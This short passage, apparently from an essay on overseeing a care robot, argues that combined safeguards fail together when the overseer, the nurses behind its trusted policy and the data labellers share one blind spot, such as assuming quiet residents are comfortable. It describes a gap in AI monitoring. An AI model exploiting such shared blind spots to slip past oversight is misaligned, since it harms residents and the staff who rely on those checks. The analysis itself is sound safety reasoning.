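Combining designs should help if they fail for different reasons, as with combining measures of pain. But the overseer who approves the robot's actions, the nurses whose records define its trusted policy and the evaluators who label its training data may all work on the same ward. If they all assume that quiet residents are comfortable, the safeguards that depend on them will all miss residents who suffer quietly.
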